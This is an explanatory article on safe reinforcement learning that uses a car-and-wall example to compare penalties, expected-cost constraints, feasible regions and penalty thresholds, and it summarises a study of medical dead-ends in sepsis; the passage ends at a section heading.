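# Reachability, feasibility and penalties in safe reinforcement learning

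## What is a safe reinforcement learning agent asked to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots and the cooling of data centres. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some outcomes, such as a collision, are unacceptable however much reward the agent collects.

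An engineer can keep an agent away from such outcomes in two main ways. The first is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent fails, so that it gains nothing by failing. The second is to work out which situations still allow the agent to avoid failure, and to keep it in those situations. The difference matters most when an action causes harm only later, as when a driver speeds up towards a wall but has not yet hit it. The two approaches share a vocabulary, and both depend on first deciding what "safe" should require.

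### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a *state* $s_t$, a description of the situation that includes everything about the past that matters for the future. The agent picks an *action* $a_t$ and receives a *reward* $r(s_t, a_t)$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, either by a fixed rule or at random, with probabilities that depend only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in each state.

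Suppose a car drives straight at a wall. Its state is a pair $(d, v)$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall in cells and $v$ is the speed in cells per step, a whole number from 0 to 3. At each step the car can brake to lower its speed by 1, hold its speed, or accelerate to raise it by 1. Braking at speed 0 and accelerating at speed 3 leave the speed unchanged. The speed changes before the car moves, so a car at (10, 2) that accelerates covers 3 cells in that step and arrives at (7, 3). The reward for a step equals the new speed, in this case 3. The car fails and the run ends when $d$ is 0 or less.

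The agent's aim is to maximise the *discounted return*, the sum of all its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

For the car, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a reward that comes one step later is worth nine tenths as much. Here are two runs that start from the same state, (10, 2).

| Step | Braking in time: new speed | Distance left | Never braking: new speed | Distance left |
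|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 (crash) |
| 5 onwards | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| **Return** | **8.049** | | **10.317** | |

The car's braking run earns the most reward of any run from (10, 2) that avoids the wall, but the crash earns more. The reward does not take walls into account, so an agent that maximises it will drive into one.

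To compare policies, an algorithm needs to know how good it is to be in a given state. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect on average from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Both obey a recursion, the *Bellman equation*, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it. For the best possible policy, whose value function carries a star, it reads

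$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big] \Big),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance. The braking run shows the same split at work for a single policy. From (7, 3) onwards that run is worth 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.61, and its value at (10, 2) is therefore 3 + 0.9 × 5.61 = 8.049, as in the table. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate $V$ or $Q$ from experience by applying this recursion over and over, and then prefer the actions with the highest estimates.

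### Three ways of writing "be safe" into the problem

Every formulation starts from a *failure set*, the states that the designer declares off limits. For the car, it contains every state with $d \le 0$. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give as examples a robot that collides rapidly with surrounding objects, a car on the wrong side of the road and a patient whose blood glucose spikes. An engineer can usually specify this set without knowing how the system moves, because membership depends only on the current state. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, define the failure set by "instantaneous constraint violation". A car one cell from the wall is therefore outside the set at any speed, even if it is moving too fast to stop in time. A state like this, which has not failed but can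 no longer escape failure, is called irrecoverable.

The simplest way to use the failure set is to add a **penalty to the reward**. The problem stays an ordinary Markov decision process, so any standard algorithm applies. Designs differ in how often they impose the penalty. If the car receives a penalty of 1 once, on the step in which it crashes, the never-braking run still earns 9.588 and beats the braking run. If the single penalty is 10, the never-braking run earns 3.027, less than the braking run. Thomas and colleagues instead keep a failed system in its failed state, where it receives $-C$ at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, these penalties add up to $C/(1-0.9) = 10C$, ten times a single penalty of $C$. In either version, the problem still allows policies that fail, and such a policy can be optimal if its other rewards outweigh the penalty.

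An **expected-cost constraint** keeps safety out of the reward and gives it an account of its own. The model is the constrained Markov decision process, and the standard reference is Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, a book about a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. The controller optimises one of them and keeps the others within limits. In the safety version each step has a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$ beside its reward, with its own discount factor $\gamma_c$, and the task is

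$$\max_\pi\; V^\pi_r \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^{\,t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \xi .$$

Here $V^\pi_r$ is the policy's average return and $\xi$ is a budget. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations and list more algorithms for this one than for any other. They attribute its popularity to the cost having the same additive structure as the return, which lets methods for value functions apply to it too. One common method combines the cost with the reward, using a weight (a multiplier) that the algorithm adjusts as it learns.

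A limit on a total is the right constraint for some quantities. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay within its battery's charge until it reaches a charging station. This kind of limit suits crashes less well. If the cost is 1 on the step in which the car hits the wall and 0 otherwise, without discounting, then the expected cost is the probability of a crash per run. A budget of 0.01 therefore permits, on average, one crash in a hundred runs.

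An optimal policy will use that permission. Suppose the car drives as in the table, except that at (4, 3), after two steps, it has a 0.01 probability of holding its speed and never braking again. Its average return is 0.99 × 8.049 + 0.01 × 10.317 = 8.072, slightly higher than the best return of any policy that never crashes.

The same thing happens in a two-state problem from a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), where the best policy has to choose its action at random. Moving from the left state to the right gives +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward, whose average must not fall below zero. Staying on the left gives nothing, and being on the right gives +1 on both. Suppose three runs in four start on the left and only the first step counts. An agent that always stays on the left averages 0.25 on the main reward, and one that always moves right breaks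 the constraint. The best policy moves with probability one third, which averages 0.5 and takes the objectionable action as often as the constraint allows.

Discounting the cost can loosen the limit much further. If $\gamma_c$ is 0.9, a crash 44 steps into a run adds only $0.9^{44} \approx 0.0097$ to the total. A policy that crashes in every run then satisfies a budget of 0.01 if it crashes late enough.

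A **state constraint** removes the average. It requires that

$$s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the failure set; if chance plays a part, the condition must hold with probability 1. One crash in a hundred runs violates it, and so does one in a million. With an expected-cost constraint the designer gets the same effect only by setting the budget to exactly zero, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if practically every run costs nothing. The name varies in the literature. Wachi and colleagues use "state constraint" for a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, which is an expected-cost constraint under another name; their term for a condition that must hold at each step is "instantaneous".

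The strict version is easiest to justify when there is only one machine to lose. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Mars rover, for which a single violation may end the mission, so safety "on average" is of little use. Strictness reduces reward, as the survey of formulations also notes, though for the car the reduction is only 0.023. The harder problem is that the agent may reach a state in which no available action satisfies the constraint. The 2023 paper deals with this by assuming an emergency stop, which returns the system to its starting state whenever the agent cannot find an action that is safe with high enough probability. The car in the example has no emergency stop, so it has to look ahead to respect a state constraint.

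A *chance constraint*, which falls between average and absolute constraints, limits the probability that a run ever enters the failure set. This probability is never larger than the expected number of steps spent in failure, so a budget of 0.01 such steps, without discounting, keeps the probability of failure at or below 0.01. The converse does not hold. If one run in a hundred enters the failure set and spends 50 steps there, the probability of failure is 0.01 but the expected count is 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this inequality to enforce a chance constraint through an expected total. For a run of $T+1$ steps and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$, it assigns $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe step. If the expected total is at most zero, the probability of ever failing is at most $\delta$. With discounting,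 that probability can exceed $\delta$ by a small amount that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some policies that keep the failure probability within $\delta$ do not satisfy it.

### Safe when finished, or safe while learning

All of these conditions apply to a policy, but an agent goes through many policies during training before it settles on one. A guarantee that the final policy is safe does not rule out failures during training. In papers, "safe reinforcement learning" may refer to that guarantee or to a separate one, that no failures occur during training.

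Staying safe during training is difficult for an agent that learns by trial and error. If it learns about the wall only through its reward, it has to hit the wall to find out that this is bad. Thomas and colleagues point out that model-free algorithms, which learn from experience without building a model of how the environment changes, typically have to commit some violations before they learn to avoid them. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a standard algorithm spent roughly 50,000 training steps on forbidden grass before it reached its best return. Its reward was not designed to keep it off the grass, so the figure describes ordinary reinforcement learning and not a failed safety method. Luo and Ma (2021) report in *Learning Barrier Certificates* that earlier methods designed for safety still needed hundreds of violations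 to earn decent rewards on simple tasks whose states consisted of only two to four numbers.

Whether those failures matter depends on where they happen. A crash that would break a physical robot uses only computing time in simulation, so an engineer who trains there may reasonably care only about the result. *SPoRt* (2025), a method for adapting an existing policy to a new task while limiting the loss of safety, is an example. Its starting policy committed several violations during conventional training, but the analysis leaves them out because it uses only the final version of that policy.

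When an algorithm aims to be safe tends to go with how its safety constraint is formulated. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, algorithms that constrain cumulative cost usually aim for safety after learning has converged, while those that try to guarantee safety throughout training typically constrain each step. This pairing is common in the field but not logically necessary, since the survey also lists DOPE, an algorithm with a guarantee for an expected-cost constraint during training.

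Methods designed to guarantee zero failures during training need more than a reward to start from. Luo and Ma start with a policy that is already safe but earns almost no reward, and expand the region where the agent may move as their model of the system improves. The 2023 method of Wachi and colleagues uses its emergency stop and an estimate of how uncertain its safety predictions are. Other methods avoid the real environment during training and use a learned simulator or recorded data instead.

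A clean training record of that last sort is weak evidence that the resulting policy is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) reports violations in training and in testing separately. One of its learners, IQL, worked entirely from recorded data and so committed no violations in training. In tests on a simulated task called CarGoal1, its policy still had a violation rate of 0.116, even with a pre-trained mechanism added to correct dangerous actions.

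## How can failure be unavoidable before it has happened?

The car that never braked hit the wall on its fourth step, but its last chance to stop came on the third. At (4, 3), braking would have taken it to (2, 2) and then to a standstill one cell from the wall. Instead, the car held its speed and arrived at (1, 3). That state is irrecoverable, because even full braking from there carries the car two cells forward. A method that reacts only to the crash therefore attributes the failure to the fourth step rather than the third.

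### Which states are already lost

A car at speed $v$ that brakes at every step moves at speeds $v-1$, $v-2$ and so on down to 0. Before it stops, it covers

$$(v-1)+(v-2)+\dots+1+0 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

cells. No other choice of actions covers less ground, so the car can avoid the wall only if its distance $d$ is greater than this number.

| Speed | Cells covered while stopping | 1 cell from the wall | 2 cells | 3 cells | 4 or more cells |
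|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | can stop | can stop | can stop | can stop |
| 1 | 0 | can stop | can stop | can stop | can stop |
| 2 | 1 | crash in 1 step | can stop | can stop | can stop |
| 3 | 3 | crash in 1 step | crash in 1 step | crash in 2 steps | can stop |

The states (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 3) are therefore irrecoverable. The states marked "can stop" make up the *feasible region*, from which some policy avoids the failure set forever. For the irrecoverable states, the table gives the *time to failure*, the largest number of steps for which the car can delay the crash. The longest is two steps, from (3, 3), where braking leads to (1, 2) and the car crashes on the next step.

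An *unsafe action* is one that takes the system out of the feasible region, whether failure follows at once or later. Accelerating at (1, 0) is unsafe, and the car hits the wall immediately. Accelerating at (6, 2) is also unsafe, although it leaves the car at (3, 3), three cells from the wall.

The designer chooses the failure set but not the feasible region. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* that the failure set and the dynamics together determine which states are irrecoverable. In their example, a fast car on a low-friction surface may hit an obstacle even if it brakes as hard as it can.

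Control theorists call the feasible region the *viability kernel*, a term from viability theory, the branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin developed. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, define it for systems without randomness. With $s^\pi_t$ for the state that policy $\pi$ reaches $t$ steps after starting from $s$, and $\mathcal{F}$ for the failure set, their definition is

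$$\mathcal{K} = \{\, s : \text{some policy } \pi \text{ keeps } s^{\pi}_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for every } t \ge 0 \,\}.$$

Every state in $\mathcal{K}$ has at least one action that leads to a state in $\mathcal{K}$, because otherwise no policy could avoid failure from there. No action leads from an irrecoverable state into $\mathcal{K}$, because such an action would make the state recoverable.

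A policy may be safe from only some of the states in the kernel. A car that never changes its speed avoids the wall only if it starts at rest, so that policy's feasible region contains only states with speed 0, whereas a car that always brakes avoids the wall from every state in the kernel. So if one policy crashes from some state, another policy might still have avoided the crash from there.

### What papers mean by a "safe state"

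Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) drew similar distinctions in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* while working on industrial plant control. They call a transition "fatal" if its reward falls below a set threshold, and a state "supercritical" if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. A state is "critical" if it is not supercritical but at least one of its actions is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are "safe". By these definitions, (6, 2) is critical because accelerating there leads to (3, 3), and (7, 2) is safe because all three of its actions lead to feasible states.

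Other papers use "safe" more loosely. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) call every state outside the failure set safe in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on learning to block unsafe actions. They note that the literature uses the term inconsistently. In their example, a car is on a slope and its engine is too weak to climb back up. The car counts as safe until it crashes at the bottom, even though it is not viable.

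| Meaning of "safe state" | Used by | (7, 2) | (6, 2) | (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the failure set | Eisele and colleagues; Luo and Ma | safe | safe | safe |
| In the feasible region | Thomas and colleagues; Tan and colleagues | safe | safe | not safe |
| Every available action stays in the feasible region | Hans and colleagues | safe | not safe | not safe |

A reader who mixes up these meanings can misjudge what a method guarantees. Luo and Ma note that some earlier papers assume every state outside the failure set is viable, which is false for four of the car's states. Hans and colleagues use the strictest definition, under which a safe policy must lead from every critical state back to a safe one. A car parked at (1, 0) is in no danger while it stays there, but it cannot reverse, so by their definition no policy for this car is safe.

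### Why forbidding the crash is not enough

The simplest safety rule forbids any action that would hit the wall on the current step. At (6, 2) the rule permits accelerating, since (3, 3) is not a failure. At (3, 3) it still permits braking, which leads to (1, 2). There, every action hits the wall, so the rule permits none. Massiani and colleagues give this as the reason that keeping a controller out of the failure set one step at a time is not enough. A rule that forbids leaving the feasible region avoids the problem. It forbids accelerating at (6, 2), and every state the car can then reach has at least one permitted action.

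Engineers face the same difficulty in *model-predictive control*. At each step, the controller computes the best plan for a limited number of future steps, carries out the first action and then plans again. The plan has to satisfy the constraints only within those steps. With a horizon of two steps, a car at (6, 2) may plan to accelerate and then brake, passing through (3, 3) to (1, 2) without touching the wall. One step later, at (3, 3), no acceptable two-step plan exists. *Recursive feasibility* rules this out. It means that if an acceptable plan exists now and the controller carries out the plan's first action, an acceptable plan will also exist at the next step.

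A common way to obtain this property is a *terminal constraint*, a condition on the last state of the plan. For example, every plan might have to end with the car at rest. After the first action of an acceptable plan, the rest of that plan followed by one step of standing still is also acceptable, so the controller never runs out of plans. With a short horizon, this constraint can rule out safe actions. Three steps are too few to accelerate from speed 2 to speed 3 and then stop, so with a three-step horizon a car that starts at speed 2 could never reach speed 3. A four-step horizon is long enough to permit every safe action.

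Massiani and colleagues observe that methods without a terminal constraint typically assume that the controller can steer the system to an equilibrium from nearby states, which already implies viability. The car example also doesn't need a terminal constraint if the horizon is three steps. One step covers the action being considered, and the other two cover the longest possible delay before a crash.

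### How far ahead a method has to look

The horizon that a planner needs grows with the longest time to failure. If the car's top speed were 30 instead of 3, it could delay an unavoidable crash by up to 29 steps. Thomas and colleagues assume that every sequence of actions from an irrecoverable state enters the failure set within a fixed number of steps, $H^*$. A planner with a perfect model and a long enough horizon can then detect irrecoverable states before it enters them. Tan and colleagues make the same assumption and expect it to hold when the controls have enough influence on the system.

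A state can be irrecoverable many steps before it fails. Suppose a point's distance $x$ from a balance position doubles at every step, a controller can push it back by up to 1 each step, and the point fails at a distance of 10. At $x = 1$, a full push keeps the point in place, because $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$. At any larger $x$, the excess over 1 doubles at every step even with a full push, so failure is unavoidable. The point fails after 14 steps if it starts at $x = 1.001$, and after 24 if it starts at $x = 1.000001$. Every irrecoverable state fails in finite time, but the delay grows without limit as the start approaches the edge of the feasible region.

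Long delays also make doomed states harder to detect for an agent that learns from discounted costs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, failure has a cost of 1 and a run ends at most $H$ steps after failure becomes unavoidable. Under the best policy, the discounted cost is 0 from a safe state and at least $\gamma^{H-1}$ from a doomed one. For the car, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 2$, this lower bound is 0.9, well above 0. With $H = 100$ it is about 0.00003, a difference that could easily be lost in the error of a learned estimate.

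A state can earn a high reward even when failure is already unavoidable. Hans and colleagues simulated a gas turbine in which burning more fuel raises output but can also cause a damaging hum in the combustion chamber. Once the hum exceeds a small minimum level, each step multiplies it by twice the fuel level. The controller can lower the fuel by only 0.05 per step, so a strong hum keeps growing until the fuel is down to 0.5. By their equations, a turbine that reaches a fuel level of 0.9 and a hum of 1 earns a reward of about 3.2, compared with an average of 1.166 under the best policy. But whatever the controller does next, the reward falls below the fatal threshold of −1 within six steps.

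### What different kinds of harm require

If a harmful action ends the run at once, the agent receives the bad signal on the same step as the mistake. This happens, for example, when a parked car accelerates into a wall one cell away. To avoid such a mistake, an agent only has to predict the next state or remember what happened last time.

Handling delayed failure requires either a longer prediction or a way to pass the bad signal back to the action that caused the failure. The Bellman equation passes the signal back one step at a time, and only along transitions that the agent has experienced or can simulate. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) studies how this affects exploration. It defines a *dead-end* as a state from which every trajectory reaches an undesired end with probability 1 after a finite, possibly random, number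 of steps. The paper stresses that the agent receives a signal when it reaches the undesired end but may receive none when it enters the dead-end, which can happen much earlier.

Exploration is particularly slow when dead-ends are numerous and rewards are far from the start, a combination that "Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning" calls the bridge effect. An agent that tries actions at random then spends most of its time in runs that are already bound to fail. The paper proposes a condition called *security*, under which an agent chooses an action less often the more likely that action is to lead to a dead-end. It compares a random walk that obeys this condition with standard exploration methods in two sets of experiments, one of which includes the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

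Some harm builds up or recurs without ending the run, as when brakes wear down or a robot repeatedly strays onto forbidden grass. The reachability approach can handle gradual wear if the designer adds it to the state. The car's state would become $(d, v, w)$, with failure when the wear $w$ reaches 100, and there would be a hundred times as many states. Dividing states into feasible and irrecoverable is too coarse for recurring harm, because an agent that cannot avoid one violation should still avoid the next ten. A method for recurring harm has to measure the amount of harm, for example with an expected-cost constraint.

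*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) calls an environment recoverable if the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every state, so the definition needs no failure set. It distinguishes harmful changes from those that are only irreversible. For example, cream cannot be unmixed from coffee, but the drinker may have wanted it mixed. Dai also considers mistakes that a robot cannot undo but a human operator can, by replacing worn parts or clearing the workspace, and proposes judging a learning algorithm partly by how often it needs such resets.

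The definition counts only permanent losses of reward. The car earns nothing after it parks or crashes, so its long-run average reward is zero either way and the crash counts as recoverable. If the car receives a penalty at every step after the crash, the averages differ and the crash counts as irrecoverable.

### When chance plays a part

Suppose the road is icy and braking has no effect one time in ten. A car that brakes at every step from (7, 3) now crashes with probability 0.037. The probability is 0.271 from (4, 3), where braking has to work three times in a row, and still 1 from (3, 3).

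Even a car at speed 1 and ten cells from the wall can crash if its brakes fail ten times in a row. The definitions of Hans and colleagues count any positive probability of a crash, so every car on this road that isn't parked is in a supercritical state. Under such a strict standard, a driver has no reason to prefer (7, 3) to (3, 3).

Eisele and colleagues relax it in two ways. They call a state viable if some policy avoids failure for $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. They limit the time because they allow random disturbances of any size, which rule out guarantees over an infinite horizon. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $T$ large enough for the car to stop, (7, 3) is viable and (4, 3) is not. With $\delta = 0.01$, neither is viable. The boundary of the viable region therefore depends on the tolerance $\delta$, which the designer has to choose, as well as on the failure set and the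 dynamics.

### Dead-ends in intensive-care records

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A medical dead-end is a condition in which the patient will die whatever treatments follow. Researchers cannot test treatments on patients to see which ones kill, so the study used hospital records. The aim was to identify treatments to avoid, which requires less data than finding the best treatment.

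The method gives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The optimal action-value $Q_D^*(s,a)$ is then minus the smallest achievable probability of death after treatment $a$ in state $s$. On the icy road, the same calculation gives −0.037 for the car at (7, 3) and −1 at (3, 3). A state is a dead-end exactly when the value is −1 for every action. As a check, a second function, with a reward of +1 for recovery, estimates the best achievable chance of survival.

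To turn these values into advice, they extend the 2019 paper's security condition. A policy should choose treatment $a$ with probability at most $1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$. If a treatment carries at least an 80% risk of death, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. The rule bans only treatments after which death is certain, and it allows one with a 50% risk up to half the time even when a harmless alternative exists.

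The records came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays, and covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. Each step lasted four hours and had 44 measured variables and 25 possible treatments, which combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Fatemi and colleagues trained neural networks on three quarters of the patients to estimate the two functions, then tested them on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. They set the red-flag thresholds at estimated probabilities of 0.25 for death and 0.75 for recovery.

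Twenty-four hours before death, these thresholds marked as harmful more than 12% of the treatments given to the patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Up to 48 hours before death, they marked 2.7% of those patients as already in a dead-end, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Red flags lasting longer than eight hours occurred in 32.6% of the patients who died and 0.5% of survivors. However, 89.3% of the patients who died had no flag in their first eight hours.

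The flags clearly help predict who will die, but they are weaker evidence that death had become unavoidable. An estimated 25% risk is far from the certainty that defines a dead-end. To limit the effect of estimation errors, Fatemi and colleagues also judged each state by the median value of its treatments instead of the best one, so a state could receive a red flag while one good treatment remained. Their records of death also include cases in which a patient asked for treatment to stop. They warn against reading a red flag as a dead-end in the mathematical sense.

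It is harder still to establish whether different treatment would have saved these patients. In 151 test patients with enough data before and after their first flag, estimated values were similar beforehand for those who lived and those who died, then diverged. The treatments they received also had lower estimated values than the best five of the 25. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the deaths. But doctors choose treatments according to how ill a patient looks, and the networks had to estimate the effects of treatments that similar patients rarely received. The researchers did not test the flags on data from another hospital or ask clinicians to review the treatments the networks advised against.

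## How large must a penalty be to keep the best policy safe?

A car that accelerates at (6, 2) can delay the crash for up to three steps. Discounting then reduces the crash penalty to 73% of its size in the value of accelerating. The discounted penalty must still outweigh all the reward the car collects before it hits the wall. The *threshold penalty* is the amount above which every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe. The car's threshold can be calculated by hand. For larger systems, two theorems give upper bounds that grow exponentially with the delay before failure.

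### What happens without a penalty

Many training environments end the run when the agent fails. This already discourages failure, because the agent loses whatever it would have earned later. A car that circles a track at speed 3 forever has a return of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, so it would lose a lot by crashing. The car in front of the wall would lose much less, since it has to stop soon anyway. At (4, 3), the best safe run has a return of 2.9, while driving two more steps at speed 3 and hitting the wall on the second has a return of 5.7.

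Negative rewards make ending the run attractive. Suppose a designer who wants the car to drive fast sets the reward at each step to the speed minus 1. A parked car then loses 1 at every step forever, for a discounted total of −10. At (1, 0), driving into the wall is better, because it earns 0 and ends the run.

Instead of penalizing failure, designers of simulated walking robots often give a constant "alive bonus" for every step on which the robot stays upright. A bonus of $b$ on every step before failure has the same effect on the choice of policy as a penalty of $b$ on every step after it, because the two rewards differ by the same constant $b$ on every step of every run. An environment with an alive bonus therefore contains an implicit failure penalty. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus from three of their four test tasks so that the task reward would not already encode the safety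 objective.

### Why reward shaping cannot repair an unsafe optimum

Designers also add extra rewards to guide learning, for example for each step towards a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing which policies are optimal. The designer chooses a number $\Phi(s)$ for every state, called its potential, and adds

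$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, the potentials cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Shaping changes the return of every run from the same start by the same amount, so the best run stays the best even if it hits the wall.

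Suppose the designer gives the irrecoverable state (1, 3) a potential of −10, as a warning, and every other state a potential of 0. A car that holds its speed at (4, 3) loses 9 on entering (1, 3), because 0.9 × (−10) = −9. One step later it hits the wall and leaves (1, 3), gaining 10, which discounting reduces to 9. The loss and gain cancel, so the warning does not lower the car's return.

The designer could keep the penalty from being cancelled out by giving the crashed state a potential of −10 and ending the run there. If the crash comes after $T$ steps, the sum then keeps a term of $-10\gamma^T$, which is the same as an ordinary one-off penalty of 10 at step $T$. Shaping may still help an agent learn a safe policy faster, but only if that policy is already optimal.

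### The exact threshold for the car

Suppose the car pays a penalty $p$ once. The two theorems below charge a failure in the failed state, one step after the impact, and the same timing applies here. (If the car paid on the step of the impact, as in the earlier comparison of two runs, every one-off figure would be a tenth smaller.)

From (6, 2), the best safe run has speeds 2, 2 and 1 and then stops. It earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 4.61. The best failing run accelerates to (3, 3), brakes to (1, 2) and accelerates into the wall, which earns 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 = 7.23. The penalty arrives after three steps, so the failing run is worse only if

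$$7.23 - 0.729\,p < 4.61, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > 3.594.$$

The same comparison for some of the other unsafe actions gives lower values.

| State and unsafe action | Best safe return | Best failing return before the penalty | Steps to the crash | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), accelerate | 0 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.22 |
| (3, 2), hold speed | 1.90 | 4.70 | 2 | 3.46 |
| (4, 3), hold speed | 2.90 | 5.70 | 2 | 3.46 |
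| (5, 3), hold speed | 3.71 | 5.70 | 2 | 2.46 |
| (6, 2), accelerate | 4.61 | 7.23 | 3 | 3.59 |

The last row gives the largest penalty needed to deter any unsafe action from a feasible state, so the threshold is about 3.6. An alive bonus of 0.36 per step would have the same effect, because a crash would forfeit bonuses worth 3.6 in total. With the charge of 1 per step for slow driving, the threshold would rise by 10, to about 13.6.

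The calculation also assumes that a crashed car earns nothing more. If someone put the car back at (10, 2) after each crash and later rewards still counted towards the return, each crash would start a new run worth 8.05, and the threshold would rise to about 11.6. Massiani and colleagues note that, in general, if failure does not end the run, the penalty must also offset the rewards that the agent can collect afterwards.

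### A bound from the rewards and the delay

Finding the exact threshold requires knowing the best safe run and the best failing run from every state, and an engineer who could compute these would have little need for a penalty. Thomas and colleagues derive a bound that uses only the highest reward $r_{\max}$, the lowest reward $r_{\min}$, the discount factor and the longest delay before failure. In their version, a failed system receives a reward of $-C$ at every later step.

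Let $H$ be the largest number of steps from an unsafe action to failure, counting the action itself. At best, a failing run earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ forever, which makes its return

$$\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\max} \;-\; \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,C.$$

After a safe action, the agent can stay in the feasible region. At worst, it earns $r_{\min}$ at every step there, or $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The safe action is certain to be better if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ gives

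$$(1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max} - \gamma^H C < r_{\min},$$

and solving for $C$ gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

The paper undercounts the delay by one step. Its assumption measures the delay from the irrecoverable state, but its proof uses the same number from the unsafe action, one step earlier. Suppose a safe action earns 0 forever, while an unsafe one earns 1, leads to an irrecoverable state that earns 1 again, and then fails. The delay from the irrecoverable state is one step, and with $H=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$ the formula gives 0.11. At $C=0.15$, however, the unsafe action is worth 1.9 − 8.1 × 0.15 = 0.685, so the optimal policy fails. With $H=2$, the formula gives 0.235, which is exactly the threshold in this example.

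For the car, the rewards run from 0 to 3 and $H$ is 3, so the bound is $C > 3/0.729 - 3 = 1.115$ per step. A penalty of that size on every step forever is equivalent to a one-off penalty of about 11.2, three times the exact threshold. The bound is loose here because it assumes that the failing car has a speed of 3 on every step and that the safe car earns nothing. In fact, the failing car has to brake once to last three steps, and the safe run from (6, 2) earns 4.61.

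The factor $1/\gamma^H$ dominates when failure is slow. The next table keeps the car's rewards and changes only the delay and the discount factor.

| Steps from unsafe action to failure | Penalty per later step, $\gamma=0.9$ | Same penalty paid once, $\gamma=0.9$ | Same penalty paid once, $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.12 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 5.60 | 56 | 32 |
| 50 | 579 | 5,791 | 196 |
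| 100 | 112,943 | 1.13 million | 520 |

If a mistake takes 100 steps to cause a crash, the penalty may need to be over a million, even if no single reward exceeds 3. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the required penalty much smaller, because the agent then gives distant consequences more weight.

If a run ends with no further reward, then $C=0$ and the same inequality becomes $r_{\min} > r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)$. When this holds, ending the run is enough to keep the best policy safe, without a penalty. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a delay of three steps, the agent's lowest reward must be more than 27% of its highest.

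### When a finite threshold exists

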